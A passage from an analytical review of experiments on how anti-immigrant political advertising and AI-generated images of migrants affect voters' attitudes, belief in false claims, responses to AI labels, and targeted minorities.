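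Schmuck and Matthes nevertheless conclude that the posters can raise support for the party indirectly. People with more negative automatic reactions also expressed more hostility, and more hostile people were more willing to vote FPÖ. But the researchers could randomly assign the posters but not the attitudes. FPÖ supporters may have disliked Muslims for years, in which case the link between hostility and voting would exist without any poster. The reported paths add up to about 0.3 points on the voting scale, too little to distinguish from zero with so few people.

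The result for automatic reactions is fragile too. During the survey, a terrorist killed 12 people at a Christmas market in Berlin. The researchers excluded the 56 people who took part on that day or later, leaving 174. With those 56 included, the effect on automatic reactions shrank from 0.12 to 0.05 and was no longer statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain it. The researchers suggest that the attack overshadowed the posters.

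### Whether the words or the picture do the work

In another Austrian experiment, 471 people looked at a double page of the free newspaper *Heute* for at least thirty seconds. It contained an FPÖ advertisement or, for the control group, a commercial one. The FPÖ slogan presented immigrants as a threat either to jobs or to Austrian culture, and appeared alone or with a picture of Muslim immigrants crossing the border. The table gives the differences from the control group in points on seven-point scales, with statistically significant ones in bold.

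| Advertisement | Sense of threat to culture | Anxiety about contact with immigrants | Negative stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan about jobs | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Slogan about jobs, with picture | 0.23 | 0.12 | **0.42** |
| Slogan about culture | 0.24 | 0.02 | **0.38** |
| Slogan about culture, with picture | **0.42** | **0.43** | **0.39** |

The slogan about jobs had no effect by itself. With the picture, it strengthened stereotypes, such as that immigrants are aggressive, but still did not increase worry about jobs. The slogan about culture strengthened stereotypes even without the picture, and adding the picture apparently increased anxiety. A picture of headscarves at the border fits an argument about culture, and it may also lead viewers to take an argument about jobs as one about Muslims.

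These effects had only a small influence on opinions about immigration policy. Each feeling that an advertisement aroused shifted those opinions by between 0.05 and 0.10 points. Participants already averaged 5.4 out of 7 on wanting less immigration, which left little room for change. The researchers compared each advertisement with the control, but did not directly compare the versions with and without a picture or test a picture alone. The thirty-second viewing time was also long, since people usually look at a printed advertisement for less than three seconds.

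Education seems to affect different reactions in different ways. The slogan about culture without a picture mainly affected people with less education, while the versions with a picture affected everyone. In *The effects of anti-immigrant right-wing populist ads on implicit and explicit attitudes*, Matthes and Schmuck found that such advertisements made less educated voters more anxious and more inclined to stereotypes, and so more openly hostile. Automatic reactions changed more among the better educated, possibly because educated people are more likely to notice a prejudiced thought and reject it before they answer. In Schmuck and Matthes's *How Anti-immigrant Right-wing Populist Advertisements Affect Young Voters*, an experiment with 162 pupils, advertisements about either kind of threat made attitudes to immigrants more negative.

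*Effects of Right-Wing Populist Political Advertising on Implicit and Explicit Stereotypes* (Arendt, Marquart and Matthes, 2015) also found a split between automatic and stated reactions. The study showed 186 people zero, two, four or six posters that portrayed foreigners as criminals. The posters didn't change participants' stated views on foreigners' criminality, but they strengthened the automatic association between "foreigner" and "criminal", even in people who rejected the message as they read it. How much this matters depends on whether such associations influence what people do, which psychologists dispute.

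Cheerful pictures may work differently. *Positively Valenced, Calming Political Ads* describes an experiment in which 164 people saw three calm, positive advertisements from a European right-wing party, three alarming ones from the same party, or unrelated ones. After the calm advertisements, people's stated opinions matched their automatic reactions more closely, apparently because they thought less before answering. Calm pictures could therefore help a campaign like the AfD's in Saxony-Anhalt, with its beaming people and landscapes, if its viewers already have hostile gut reactions, but the experiment doesn't show that such pictures create hostility.

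### What the studies add up to

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* combines the results of many experiments, including some on hate content unrelated to elections. In eight experiments with 1,803 people, exposure made stated attitudes toward the targeted group more negative by an average of 0.41 standard deviations (a measure of how much people normally differ from each other). This is a moderate effect, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.82.

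Results varied so much that a new experiment of the same kind could find anything from a strong reduction in hostility to a very strong increase. For negative stereotypes, the average effect across nine experiments was 0.28, which was not quite statistically significant. Two small experiments found no effect on support for political violence. Hateful material probably makes people somewhat more hostile on average, but the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular poster.

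### AI-made pictures

Apparently, no published experiment has yet compared the attitudes, policy views or party support of people shown hostile AI-generated images of migrants with those of people shown none. The closest studies use such images for other purposes.

*Refugee Characteristics and Public Attitudes* reports an experiment with 2,000 people in Italy in 2024 and 2025. Participants saw Midjourney pictures of refugees and asylum seekers, and the researchers randomly varied traits such as sex, religion, ethnic origin and social class. People consistently supported integration more when the picture showed a woman. Parties that fill their pictures with young men are therefore choosing the refugees whom Italians are less willing to support. But every participant saw a picture and none of the pictures was propaganda, so the experiment can't show how a party's poster changes existing opinions.

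Other experiments cast doubt on the idea that adding AI-generated visuals is enough to make a message more persuasive. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans false stories as text, with AI-generated images, or as video. Participants found all versions of a story about the missing flight MH370 equally credible, but the results differed for a story about the war in Ukraine. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) compared an AI-generated video with AI-generated images and plain text, and the video did not have the stronger effect the researchers expected. None of these messages was about a minority, and a picture of a threatening man may arouse different feelings from a picture of an aeroplane.

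Many people also do not realize that a picture is AI-generated. In two experiments, 890 German speakers saw posts by fictional charities with real photographs or AI-generated images. A mostly young and highly educated group was good at telling them apart, but in a sample that better reflected the population, the average person struggled unless the post carried a notice.

Recognising a fake may not protect people from it. In *Beyond Credibility*, 802 people saw one of several misleading videos of a politician. Viewers found the deepfake and a cruder manipulation hard to believe, but both left them with a false belief, and the deepfake also damaged the politician's image. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a similar result from more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. These videos attacked a named person, so the finding may not extend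 to images of invented migrants. If it does, the defence that nobody takes such images for real is much weaker.

Researchers in Bremen, including Stephanie Geise, who led the study of German parties on Instagram, have tested how about 1,000 German internet users respond to AI images in political advertisements. The experiment measures credibility, emotions and political mobilisation, but the announcement contains no results (ZeMKI, 2025).

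### Whether labels work

*No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues, 2025) reports the label experiment whose pictures are most like those used in campaigns. The researchers used Grok to illustrate ten false claims, five about immigration and five about climate change. One picture showed an invented scene of refugees pitching tents in a public park. Each of 1,018 people in the Netherlands saw one post, either without a notice or with one of three: "Made with AI", a warning from independent fact-checkers, or a note added by other readers. With all three notices, people were also told that the claim was misleading.

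On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the picture's credibility at 3.72 without a notice, 3.50 with the AI label, 3.46 with the fact-check and 3.33 with the readers' note. Ratings were lower with each notice, as expected, but the differences were not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in belief in the claim.

The results were clearer for the 516 people who saw a post about immigration. The readers' note cut belief in the false claim from 3.31 to 2.56, a drop of 0.37 standard deviations. It also made the picture less credible, especially to the people most hostile to immigration, perhaps because they had found it more credible initially. In the main comparison, neither the AI label nor the fact-check had a significantly different effect from showing no notice. In an additional analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers did find that the AI label reduced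 belief in the claims about immigration.

The label in this experiment went further than the AI Act requires, because it also marked the claim as misleading. Weikmann and colleagues left out pictures that testers had easily recognised as artificial, so the results don't apply to the glossiest campaign images. They asked participants whether the event had happened, but not what they thought of refugees.

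In other experiments, labels reduced belief somewhat more reliably, but the pictures were different. *Labeling AI-generated media online*, one of the main studies, excluded posts with discriminatory language or imagery to avoid harming participants. The precaution was reasonable, but as a result, evidence often cited in favour of labels provides little information about how they work on the pictures that provoke the most complaints.

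Labels can also mislead. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested them on 1,354 people in the United States and the EU, using true and false claims with human-made and AI-made pictures. Labels lowered belief in false claims with AI-made pictures, as intended. But they also made participants more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. A genuine photograph of refugees with a false caption would gain credibility from having no label.

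In the German-language experiments with fictional charities, labelling images as AI-generated made the message and its source less credible to people far from the political centre, so a refugee charity that labels its images honestly may lose credibility with them. A charity may prefer AI images because they protect real refugees from recognition, and giving that reason seems to improve how people respond. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises work by Li and Lu, who found that people responded better to generated news images when the publisher gave privacy as the reason than when it mentioned saving money. They still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs.

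Sharing is harder to influence than belief. *Unspectacular Feed* reports that labels that only identify content as AI-generated have little effect on whether people intend to engage with a post, and that warnings about harm are better at discouraging sharing. The label experiments described here did not measure fear or anger, so they cannot show whether a label reduces the emotional response.

### The people in the pictures

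Most experiments test how the majority reacts. In *Negative Stereotypical Portrayals of Muslims in Right-Wing Populist Campaigns*, Schmuck, Matthes and Paul instead showed right-wing populist advertisements to young Muslims in a laboratory experiment with 145 participants. Those who saw the advertisements felt more discriminated against, which lowered their self-esteem.

*Neighboring Groups and Political Attacks* reports two experiments, in the United States and Canada, with an invented campaign video that combined photographs, text, music and actors' voices. In different versions, the politician attacked immigrants in general, attacked a particular group (Latinos in the United States, South Asians in Canada), or talked about jobs and the economy. Both attacks had large effects on how members of the targeted group felt and how they rated the politician. People reacted much the same way to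 attacks on a closely related group. An American-born Latino, for example, may feel attacked by a video about immigrants. The experiments used complete videos, so they don't show how much the pictures contributed.

Focus group findings are consistent with the experiments, though they can't establish cause and effect. Schmuck (2017), in *Wahrnehmung rechtspopulistischer Wahlkampagnen*, reports that anti-immigrant campaigns may make immigrants feel more discriminated against, identify less with the country and think worse of the majority.

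The Oversight Board's majority argued that hateful posts drive migrants out of public debate. The experiments support the claim that such attacks hurt the people they target, but they didn't measure whether those people then stop speaking. They also show that this harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone else. A young Muslim in Germany or Austria can conclude from a poster that a large party wants people like her gone, even if the poster wins no votes and changes nobody else's mind.

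### Votes

None of these experiments measured real votes. The Austrian study of anti-Muslim posters came closest, with a question about whether people would ever vote FPÖ, and found no direct effect. The Czech judges' rough comparison of SPD's results in Liberec also showed no gain. There is therefore not enough evidence to say confidently whether AI images win elections.

Experiments that show people an image once may miss the effects of seeing such images repeatedly for years. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that long-term studies of media effects are rare, and cite one by the political scientists Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof on tabloids and Euroscepticism in England. Many people in Merseyside stopped buying the *Sun* after its false reporting on the Hillsborough football disaster of 1989. Foos and Bischof compared attitudes there with those elsewhere and found that Euroscepticism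 had fallen in Merseyside. This suggests that sustained hostile coverage can shift political opinion over years. A similar study of AI images would need a region where people saw few of them, which may be hard to find because social media spreads them across regions.
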